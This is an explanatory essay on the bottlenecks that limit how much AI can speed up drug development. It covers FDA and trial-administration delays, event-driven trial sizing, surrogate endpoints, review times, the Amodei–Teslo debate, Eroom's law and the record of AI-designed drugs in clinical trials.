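Before a company can enrol a patient in a US trial, it needs the FDA's permission, an ethics committee's approval and a contract with each hospital. The FDA lets a trial begin 30 days after it receives the application, unless it objects. But ethics approval and contracts can add up to 13 months, according to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department.

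Preparing the application takes longer still. Companies that ask the FDA for a meeting beforehand submit their application an average of 380 days after the request. HHS attributes part of this delay to the FDA's failure to explain what it requires. Some companies spend months on data that a small first trial does not need, such as a full description of how they would manufacture the drug commercially.

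These delays are legal and administrative, and other countries have shorter ones. In Australia, most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. HHS reports that Australian trials can begin within 70 days of the final plan. HHS announced its own reforms in June 2026 and expects clearer FDA requirements to save 6 to 12 months before the first trial. That would cut the 171 months to between 159 and 165, a speedup of at most 1.08. One of the main proposals is a pilot in which outside institutions would help companies prepare applications while the FDA reviews the data as they arrive. The pilot was still at the consultation stage when HHS announced it.

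The next step is to recruit patients, and a phase 3 trial enrols 630 on average, according to Sertkaya and colleagues. If 35 hospitals each enrol one patient a month, recruitment takes 18 months. Doubling the number of hospitals would halve the time but require 35 more contracts, and the new hospitals might compete with other trials for the same patients. HHS also blames slow recruitment on narrow eligibility rules, doctors' lack of time and costs to patients. AI could help by searching health records for eligible patients. If this raised enrolment at the original 35 hospitals to 1.5 patients a month each, recruitment would take 12 months.

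### Waiting for enough events

Many phase 3 trials count events, such as deaths, heart attacks or broken bones, and end when enough of them have happened. The result is a hazard ratio (HR), which is the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate in the control group. A drug with a hazard ratio of 0.75 cuts the rate by a quarter. If the two groups are the same size, the number of events needed is

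Events = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

Here z₁ depends on how strict the statistical test is, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The term z₂ depends on the trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. For 90% power, z₂ is 1.28.

The formula follows from how precisely a trial can measure the hazard ratio. After d events, the standard error of ln HR is about 2/√d. The trial has the chosen power when the true ln HR is z₁ + z₂ standard errors away from zero, the value for a drug with no effect. Solving |ln HR| = (z₁ + z₂) × 2/√d for d gives the formula.

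A trial needs about 88 events to detect a hazard ratio of 0.5, about 508 for a ratio of 0.75, and nearly 3,800 for a weak drug with a ratio of 0.9. The formula for the required number of events does not include the number of patients, because that number affects only how quickly the events accumulate.

A hypothetical trial that enrols 50 patients a month, up to 1,000 in total, illustrates how this affects trial length. Half of untreated patients have an event within two years, and event rates stay constant over time.

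| Drug and patients | Events needed | Length of trial (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Drug cuts the event rate by a quarter | 508 | 39 |
| Same drug, in patients with twice the event rate | 508 | 25 |
| Drug halves the event rate | 88 | 13 |
| Drug halves the event rate, but the trial enrols only 25 patients a month | 88 | 19 |

The last row could describe a drug that works in only half of patients. If the trial were open to everyone, the drug would cut the overall event rate by about a quarter, and the trial would take about 39 months. If a test can identify the patients who benefit, a trial restricted to them takes 19 months, even though it recruits at half the speed. AI that designs a stronger drug or finds such a test can shorten the trial, whereas faster analysis of the results would save a few weeks at most.

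A highly effective drug still needs safety data. A company has to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. The 13-month trial would have enrolled only about 670 people, half of them in the control group. For this reason, the FDA can ask for a larger or longer trial even if the benefit is already clear.

### Trials that change as they go

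Researchers often don't know in advance how large a drug's effect will be, so they plan for a modest one and look at the results before the trial ends. Each look is another chance for a false positive. With five looks at the 5% level, an ineffective drug would have about a 14% chance of appearing to have an effect. Trials therefore set a stricter threshold for stopping early, which only a large effect is likely to meet.

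Adaptive trials can stop early or change course as results come in, following rules fixed in advance. A trial might drop a dose that works poorly or enrol more of the patients who seem to benefit. Under a "master protocol", several drugs can share one control group and one set of hospital contracts. HHS plans to clarify its guidance on adaptive designs and to simplify ethics approval. These designs save time on statistics and administration, but they cannot shorten the wait for an outcome that takes years to appear.

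### Slow diseases and surrogate endpoints

Under the event formula, trials need the most patient-years when events are rare. Osteoporosis drugs, for example, aim to prevent fractures. If 2% of untreated patients have a fracture each year and a drug cuts the rate by a quarter, a trial needs about 29,000 patient-years to record 508 fractures, which means following 10,000 patients for nearly three years. According to Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), actual phase 3 trials of these drugs enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster trials.

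A trial can finish sooner if it measures a surrogate endpoint instead of a clinical one. A clinical endpoint measures how patients feel, function or survive, and a surrogate endpoint is an earlier sign that predicts this, such as bone density in place of fractures. In 2001 the FDA approved imatinib, a leukaemia drug, because it improved patients' blood counts, and deaths from the disease later fell sharply.

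Wong and colleagues' data suggest how much time surrogates can save. Drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogates, took a median of 4.9 years from the start of human testing to the application for approval, compared with 7.2 years for drugs in no special programme. Surrogates cannot account for the whole difference, because the FDA reserves accelerated approval for serious diseases and promising drugs.

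Surrogates also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours. Each year saved in bringing a treatment to market was associated with 7% to 23% more investment.

A drug can improve a surrogate without helping patients, so researchers first have to show that the surrogate predicts the outcome. This requires data from many completed trials. Getting bone density accepted as a surrogate in osteoporosis trials took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process more than scientific difficulty. AI could find candidate surrogates faster, but companies would still have to share their data and regulators would have to accept the results.

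### The review clock

The FDA aims to complete a standard review in 10 months and a priority review, for drugs that could be a major improvement, in six. For most new drugs, the review period starts 60 days after the company applies, so the goals amount to 12 and eight months from application. The FDA's decision may be to reject the drug or ask for more data, which probably helps explain why Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate of 16.2 months is longer than either goal.

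Review used to take much longer. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* reports a median review time of 26.6 months before October 1992, when a new law let the FDA hire reviewers with fees charged to companies. From 2012 to 2022, the median was 9.9 months. Much of the earlier delay therefore came from a staff shortage that money could fix.

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a programme to shorten some reviews to one or two months. Companies could win a "national priority voucher" for a drug that met one of five goals, such as treating a large unmet need or being affordable. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs received vouchers and the FDA had approved 12 of them by November 2026. They include the first gene therapy for inherited hearing loss. Several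 approvals came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. Cutting eight months from the full 171 months is a speedup of 1.05.

The programme may already be over. Makary left the FDA in May 2026, and the agency has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had shelved the programme, but HHS denies this. McGovern counts five approvals of voucher drugs since May, while pharmaphorum's *Are Makary's priority review vouchers about to be canned?* (2026) reports none under the programme. The two latest approvals bypassed the programme's council, which may partly explain the different counts.

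Critics said the choice of drugs was opaque and possibly political. Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost an insult to the reviewers, according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reviewing a few favoured drugs quickly can also take reviewers away from the others. The FDA has few to spare, with over 1,000 open jobs after many staff left in 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

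Regulators can use AI to make up for some of this shortage. In June 2025, the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant that helps them read and summarise documents. Even if AI halved a 10-month review, it would save only five of the 171 months. The law firm Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that delays in the US come from the regulatory process, and that AI cannot remove them while the process stays the same.

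### One trial or two

The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful trials before approving a drug, though it has made many exceptions. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial would normally be enough if other evidence supported it. Vinay Prasad then ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products.

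Requiring two trials reduces the risk of approving a drug that only looked effective by chance. A drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. Its chance of appearing beneficial in two trials is 0.025², or about 6 in 10,000. Prasad and Makary reply that a second trial adds less than it once did because companies no longer test substances at random. Companies usually know how a drug works and can check whether it changes the body as expected.

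The reliability of approval based on a single trial depends on how many of the tested drugs work. If one in ten does, and trials have 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, then testing 10,000 drugs in one trial each leads to the approval of 900 that work and 225 that do not, so one approved drug in five is useless. If half of the drugs work, the figures are 4,500 and 125, and fewer than 3% of approved drugs are useless. AI that chose better candidates would therefore strengthen the case for requiring only one trial.

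The FDA put the policy into draft guidance in June 2026. The agency asks for either a highly persuasive trial or strong supporting evidence, and prefers clinical endpoints to surrogates where feasible, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The draft also allows a less strict statistical threshold in some cases. But the usual threshold may be too lax for a drug that seemed unlikely to work beforehand, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) points out. The calculation above follows the same reasoning.

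The FDA's single-trial default will probably save more money than time. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. But when companies run two trials at the same time, dropping one shortens the project only if the trials were competing for patients or hospitals. Many cancer and rare-disease drugs already needed only one trial, so the medical news outlet AJMC expects the main effect to be on drugs for common diseases. Prasad and Makary predict a surge in drug development, but BioCentury considers that unlikely (*FDA's prosaic single-trial default standard*, 2026).

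Some treatments cannot have an ordinary trial because doctors design them for a single patient's mutation. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a "Plausible Mechanism" Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a separate draft policy for these. The policy's future is less certain since Makary's departure. The FDA's acting head has backtracked on some policies Makary announced in journal articles, according to RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*.

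### How COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use that December.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna settles on the design | 13 January | – |
| First volunteer receives a dose | 16 March | 63 |
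| Phase 3 trial begins | 27 July | 133 |
| First results on protection | 16 November | 112 |
| Application to the FDA | 30 November | 14 |
| Emergency authorisation | 18 December | 18 |

Counting from the design, the whole process took 340 days, about a tenth of the usual time from preclinical work to approval. Even if the design had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived only two days sooner. The design was quick because researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses and the use of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions into cells.

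Most of the other time savings came from funding and changes in procedure. Moderna started its phase 2 and phase 3 trials before finishing follow-up in the previous phase. The US government paid for large-scale manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so doses were ready when authorisation came. Existing trial networks and widespread public interest helped Moderna recruit 30,000 volunteers in about three months. The FDA prioritised the application and authorised the vaccine for emergency use, which requires less evidence than full approval.

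The wait for cases was short because the disease was spreading fast and the vaccine was very effective. The trial's plan called for 151 cases of COVID-19. The first analysis had 95, of which 90 were in the placebo group. Two weeks later there were 196. A trial of the same size could have taken years to accumulate that many cases when few people were catching the disease.

Some waiting remained for biological reasons, since volunteers needed two doses four weeks apart and then time to develop immunity. The FDA also chose to require at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the volunteers, based on how long most serious side effects of vaccines take to appear.

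### Amodei's case for one-year trials

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei uses these vaccines to argue that clinical trials need not prevent rapid acceleration in medicine. He accepts that bureaucracy slows trials down, but thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worthwhile. Drugs that work very well get through faster. If AI produced many such drugs, Amodei thinks each could take about a year from start to finish, and companies could develop many in parallel.

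This matters for Amodei's prediction of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten. He expects researchers to need "a few tries" in people for some treatments, with each try building on the last. A decade allows only one complete attempt if each takes about seven years from first human test to approval, but several if each takes one year. Amodei also expects AI to produce better cell and animal models, or even simulations, so that researchers need fewer attempts.

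The event formula supports him on one important point, since testing a drug that halves the event rate takes about a sixth as many events as testing one that cuts it by a quarter. But the best drugs of recent years have taken much longer than a year. Wong and colleagues found that drugs the FDA labelled "breakthrough" because of promising early results took a median of 5.2 years from the start of human testing to the application for approval. The fastest quarter took up to 3.8 years. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* mentions one unusually fast case, the cancer drug adagrasib, which took 2.9 years. AI might produce drugs far better than any of these, but a stronger effect would not shorten the time spent on contracts or recruitment.

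Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months. Moderna gave its first dose about two months after designing its vaccine, and two months after that dose it still had no results on whether the vaccine protected people from disease. To approve it at either point, regulators would have had to accept a different kind of evidence, such as antibody levels or the results of deliberately infecting volunteers.

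### Teslo's reply

Teslo argues that Amodei confused a trial's chance of success with its speed when he said in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. A company that is almost certain its drug works still has to recruit patients, ship the drug and wait for the outcome. Her main example is osteoporosis, where tests in rats predict the effects of drugs so well that about 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis candidates remain in late-stage development, because the trials are so long and expensive.

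The example is convincing about success rates, but it leaves open how a drug's strength affects the length of its trial. Even a drug that is certain to work needs a long trial if its effect is small. If a new osteoporosis drug halved the fracture rate in the earlier example, the trial would need about 6,000 patient-years instead of 29,000. A company could then enrol 2,000 patients for three years or 6,000 for one. Teslo's point holds better for ageing, where the benefits may take decades to appear and enrolling more patients can't shorten the wait.

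Teslo also argues that AI depends on data from the trials it is supposed to speed up. Most AI systems for drug development are trained on data from cells and animals, which are often poor guides to human biology. Better predictions would require more data from people, and the pace of early trials limits how quickly those data can be collected. Amodei expects better models to reduce the need for trials, but if Teslo is right, companies will first have to run more of them. Delays before phase 1 would then matter more than their share of the 171 months suggests.

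In a later essay, *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) predicts that regulation and trials will limit medicine more than ever in the age of AI. Amdahl's law supports this if the limit is measured as a share of total time, since trials and review take up half of the 171 months today and would take up 73% if discovery were instant. She also notes that the number of new drugs per dollar of research spending fell for decades while scientific tools improved enormously. The doctors who treated a baby known as KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone cannot easily do the same for other children, partly because regulation makes manufacturing expensive.

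Amodei agrees that such constraints will limit AI at first, but expects AI to help people find ways around them, for example by improving the trial system or helping to create places with less bureaucracy. Teslo thinks this depends mainly on political will, as with housing, which remains scarce although builders have long known how to build more. The FDA's record partly supports both views. The 1992 law on fees helped produce a lasting reduction in review times without any advance in computing. The voucher programme made some reviews much faster within a year, but stalled when the commissioner who had started it left.

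## What faster tools have done for drug development

Drug companies had much faster research tools long before today's AI. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules in a year. The cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing has become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) contrasts these gains with the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug, which rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010.

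### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, a roughly hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called the trend Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

Amdahl's law can explain why faster chemistry and sequencing helped so little, but not why productivity fell. In the formula, speeding up one step never slows the whole process, so the worst possible result is a speedup of 1, which means no change. Something else must have become more expensive or less successful. Drugs were more likely to fail in trials by the 2010s than in the 1970s, and failures account for most of the cost of each successful drug.

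One cause is the industry's past success. When a patent expires, other companies can sell generic copies, often at about a tenth of the original price. Generics made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now make up over 90%, according to Scannell's *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*. A new drug for high blood pressure has to beat good, cheap generics, so companies have moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where their methods have worked badly. They have also given up some productive methods for good reasons. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers tried out compounds on patients in ways that would now horrify people.

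Scannell and Bosley suspect that the industry has been running out of good tests, meaning laboratory and animal experiments that show which compounds will work in people. They object to another common explanation, that the easy discoveries came first, because its proponents rarely define an easy discovery except by pointing out that later ones cost more. There is also no shortage of untested compounds or biological targets.

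### When a better test beats more tests

Scannell and Bosley call the quality of a test its predictive validity, defined as the correlation between a candidate's score on the test and its later result, ideally in patients. A correlation of 1 would mean the test ranks candidates perfectly, and 0 would mean it does no better than chance.

In their model, each candidate has a test score Y and a true result R, both of which follow a bell curve. A company advances candidates that score at least y, and a candidate works if its true result is at least r. The success rate among the advanced candidates is

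Success rate = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

Testing more candidates lets the company set a higher bar for the ones it advances. The table applies the model to a hypothetical search in which one candidate in 100 would work. The company advances only the top-scoring one in every 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 it tests.

| Correlation between test and true result | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
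|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 23% | 35% | 46% |

Suppose the company tests 10,000 candidates for each one it advances, and the correlation is 0.4. Testing ten times as many candidates raises the success rate from 21% to 28%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 instead increases the success rate to 35%, about the same as testing 100 times as many candidates. With a correlation of 0.1, even testing a thousand times as many barely raises the success rate.

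When a company chooses among 100 candidates, testing ten times as many helps slightly more than raising the test's correlation with the outcome it predicts by 0.1. Improving the test helps more when companies already screen thousands of candidates, as they do in drug discovery.

The same table shows how productivity could fall as tools get faster. If a company goes from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 but uses a quicker test with a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.5, its success rate falls from 23% to 21%. Scannell and Bosley think something like this happened as the industry came to rely on tests of isolated molecules. Good tests also tend to become obsolete because they find good drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked so well that companies had little reason to look for more. The diseases that remained were the ones with poor models.

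This is still a hypothesis. In the model, a small drop in predictive validity could cancel a large gain in speed, but companies rarely measure these correlations, so the size of any drop is unknown.

Several weaker tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, one candidate in ten would work. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one working drug for every 14 candidates screened, while three tests in a row with correlations of 0.6 find one for every 70, because each test wrongly rejects some good candidates. An extra test can even lower the success rate if it mostly repeats an earlier one and predicts little about how patients will respond.

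Fewer failures also save time, as with the abandoned projects in the 100-week example. If a company tries one drug after another, with each attempt taking five years and 21% succeeding, the average wait for a success is about 24 years. Raising the success rate to 35% would reduce the wait to about 14 years. Halving the length of every attempt instead would reduce it to about 12 years.

### A modest recovery since 2010

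The decline stopped around 2010. The FDA used to approve 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and approvals have since roughly doubled. Charles River Laboratories, a company that runs preclinical tests, counted 20 approvals in 2005 and 46 in 2025.

Scannell attributes much of the improvement to better prediction. Genetic methods have made it easier to find patients who share an underlying fault, often in rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, and researchers can build fairly accurate models of such diseases. So cheap sequencing eventually helped, but mainly where it improved the choice of drug and patient. It has done much less for common diseases with many causes. Each new drug also now has fewer eligible patients on average.

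Costs have continued to rise, but more slowly. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that large companies spent $1.19 billion per late-stage drug in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. A doubling every nine years would have taken the figure to $3.8 billion. The industry's financial recovery depends heavily on GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. Deloitte estimates that the return on research in 2025 was 7.0% with these drugs and 2.9% without them.

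### AI-designed drugs in trials

By autumn 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor, cites an estimate of more than 173 AI-designed programmes in clinical development in early 2026, but warns that such counts depend on each publisher's definitions. AIplusInfo, a website about AI, compares the 173 with about 24 in late 2023. Looser use of the label "AI-designed" may explain part of this sevenfold rise.

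At least three of these drugs have reached phase 3 or gone beyond it.

| Drug and company | Disease | What AI did | Stage | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped assess over 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Optimised an antibody | Two phase 3 trials of 786 people each | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
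| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Scarring of the lungs | Proposed the target and the molecule | Phase 3 trial of about 320 people | Results in October 2029 |

pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) expects the decision on zasocitinib in mid-March. In two phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, identified the compound in 2020. If the FDA approves it on time, the journey from compound to approval will have taken six to seven years, compared with an average of nearly ten from the start of preclinical work.

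But zasocitinib is weak evidence for what AI can do. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation and aimed at a known target, and its head of research rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". The timeline was also short partly because doctors can see within four months whether psoriasis has cleared.

### Success rates by phase

AIplusInfo reports that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs succeed in phase 1, compared with 40–65% of conventional ones. That advantage is much smaller against the FDA's general figures, reproduced by AIAIAI.FYI, which are about 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25–30% for phase 3. The FDA's phase 3 figure is far below the 58% that Teslo cites, so success rates from different sources are hard to compare.

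Too few AI-designed drugs have finished phases 2 and 3 to give reliable success rates for those stages. The results so far are mixed. Zasocitinib and rentosertib did well, but one AI candidate failed in an early phase 2 trial, and another company dropped its candidate in phase 1. Fortune (2025) reports that the AI company Recursion tested a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels in a mid-stage trial, and that the drug proved safe but showed little evidence of working.

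A high pass rate in phase 1 mostly shows that the drugs are safe enough to continue testing. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter trials and the pass rates for the three phases are 70%, 33% and 58%. Then 700 reach phase 2, 231 reach phase 3 and 134 succeed. If AI raises the phase 1 rate to 85%, 163 succeed, but companies have to run 850 phase 2 trials instead of 700. Raising only the phase 2 rate, from 33% to 40%, gives almost the same number of successes without any extra phase 2 trials.

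### Rentosertib from phase 2 to phase 3

Insilico's rentosertib is a better test of AI than zasocitinib, because generative AI proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which the lungs gradually scar and lose capacity. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, researchers had never linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

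| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2a trial starts enrolling | April 2023 | – |
| Last patient completes follow-up | August 2024 | 16 |
| *Nature Medicine* publishes the results | June 2025 | 10 |
| Insilico announces the start of phase 3 | July 2026 | 13 |
| First phase 3 patient receives a dose | September 2026 | 2 |
| Main phase 3 results expected | October 2029 | 37 |

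The two trials and the gap between them will have taken 78 months in total. Even if AI had made discovery instant, it would have saved only about 54 months, the length of the average discovery stage.

The phase 2a trial included 71 patients, divided among three doses and a placebo. After 12 weeks, lung capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on the highest daily dose and fallen by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the study, reports no serious safety problems. These results are encouraging, but they could easily overstate the benefit because a typical group had fewer than 20 patients.

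Insilico then moved straight to phase 3 in China (Insilico Medicine, 2026), skipping the larger phase 2b trial that often comes next. Citeline reported this plan in *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. Even without that trial, 41 months passed between the start of phase 2 and the first dose in phase 3, compared with an average of about 27 months in Sertkaya and colleagues' estimates. In the new trial, 47 hospitals will treat patients for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines, according to Respiratory Therapy.

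Each patient's treatment lasts three months in the phase 2a trial and a year in the phase 3 trial, which together make up about 15 of the 78 months. Much of the remaining time is spent finding patients. If recruitment took the other 13 months of the phase 2a trial, each of its 21 hospitals enrolled about one patient every four months. At that rate, the 47 hospitals in the phase 3 trial would need 26 months to enrol 320 patients. With a year of treatment, that trial would take 38 months, almost exactly the length projected in the trial registry.

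One lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, though three years would require results before the date listed in the registry. This part of the process takes 3.5 years on average, so AI has so far produced a new kind of drug without noticeably shortening its trials.

### Can AI reduce the number of failures?

Two assessments from 2026 conclude that AI has not yet made much difference to drug development as a whole. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2026), a review led by the chemist Andreas Bender, calls evidence of clinical impact "disappointingly limited". Scannell is one of its co-authors, so it does not independently confirm his earlier argument. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but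 few of the resulting medicines have moved beyond phase 2.

The review's co-author David Shaywitz writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that when he and his colleagues modelled equal improvements at different stages, better success rates in trials, especially in phase 2, had the largest effect. He says most AI work focuses on finding molecules that bind to a target, because researchers have plenty of data and quick, reliable feedback there. AlphaFold had decades of measured protein structures to learn from, but data on how a drug will affect patients are much scarcer, and a result from one type of cell may not hold in another type, or even in another laboratory.

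AI has become very good at finding molecules that bind. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude designed small proteins to attach to 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Claude worked in sessions of one or two days, while specialists have historically taken weeks or months to do such work. Between 22% and 35% of its designs bound to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. But checking designs in a laboratory still takes weeks, and Anthropic describes binding as only the first step towards a drug.

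Scannell and Bosley's model shows why success at this step may not carry over to patients. A computer's predictions can correlate strongly with the results of the next laboratory test while those results correlate weakly with outcomes in people. More candidates then pass the laboratory stage, but hardly any more of them work in patients. *Evolving Drug Discovery*, a post on venture capitalist Bruce Booth's blog LifeSciVC, similarly cautions that better models do not automatically lead to better medicines.

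Others expect AI to raise success rates. Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues argued in *AI in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* (2022) that AI could make research more productive and also improve a drug's chances in trials. Szalay calculates in an essay for the OECD that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step of discovery, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. Small gains multiply from step to step, so with those failure rates twice as many candidates would survive eight or nine steps, but only 28% more would survive three.

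Robert Nelsen, an investor whom Primack and Rychlewski quote, expects AI to transform the industry eventually, but only with more data on cells and populations and with faster regulation. Scannell thinks companies have too little reason to pay for better disease models. A new molecule can have a strong patent, but once a company's trial proves that a new approach works, competitors can pursue the same approach without having paid for the model that led to it.

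### More candidates for the same patients

If AI produces more drugs without making them more likely to work, the extra drugs will compete for trial patients. Suppose the hospitals that treat a disease can enrol 1,260 phase 3 patients a year, enough to fill two average trials. If AI leads companies to start six trials at once and they share the patients equally, each trial will take 36 months to fill instead of 12, delaying approval for every drug in the group.

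Cancer research already has many drug candidates that are unlikely to succeed. Scannell cites a count of around 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials in 2018, which companies had selected with models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Across the industry, AI has not yet greatly increased the number of drugs in development. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that 22,940 drugs were in development at the start of 2026, including those in preclinical work, and that the total has probably been flat since 2024.

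AI could relieve some of the pressure by finding eligible patients, but Bijan Salehizadeh, another investor quoted by Primack and Rychlewski, doubts that it will do much to reduce the largest costs. He expects companies to use it for statistics and for writing FDA submissions, but he expects negotiating with hundreds of hospitals and enrolling patients to remain just as laborious. If he is right, the value of having six drug candidates instead of two depends on how well companies can choose among them. A test that predicts results in patients would let them run trials of the two most promising drugs and drop the other four before recruiting patients.
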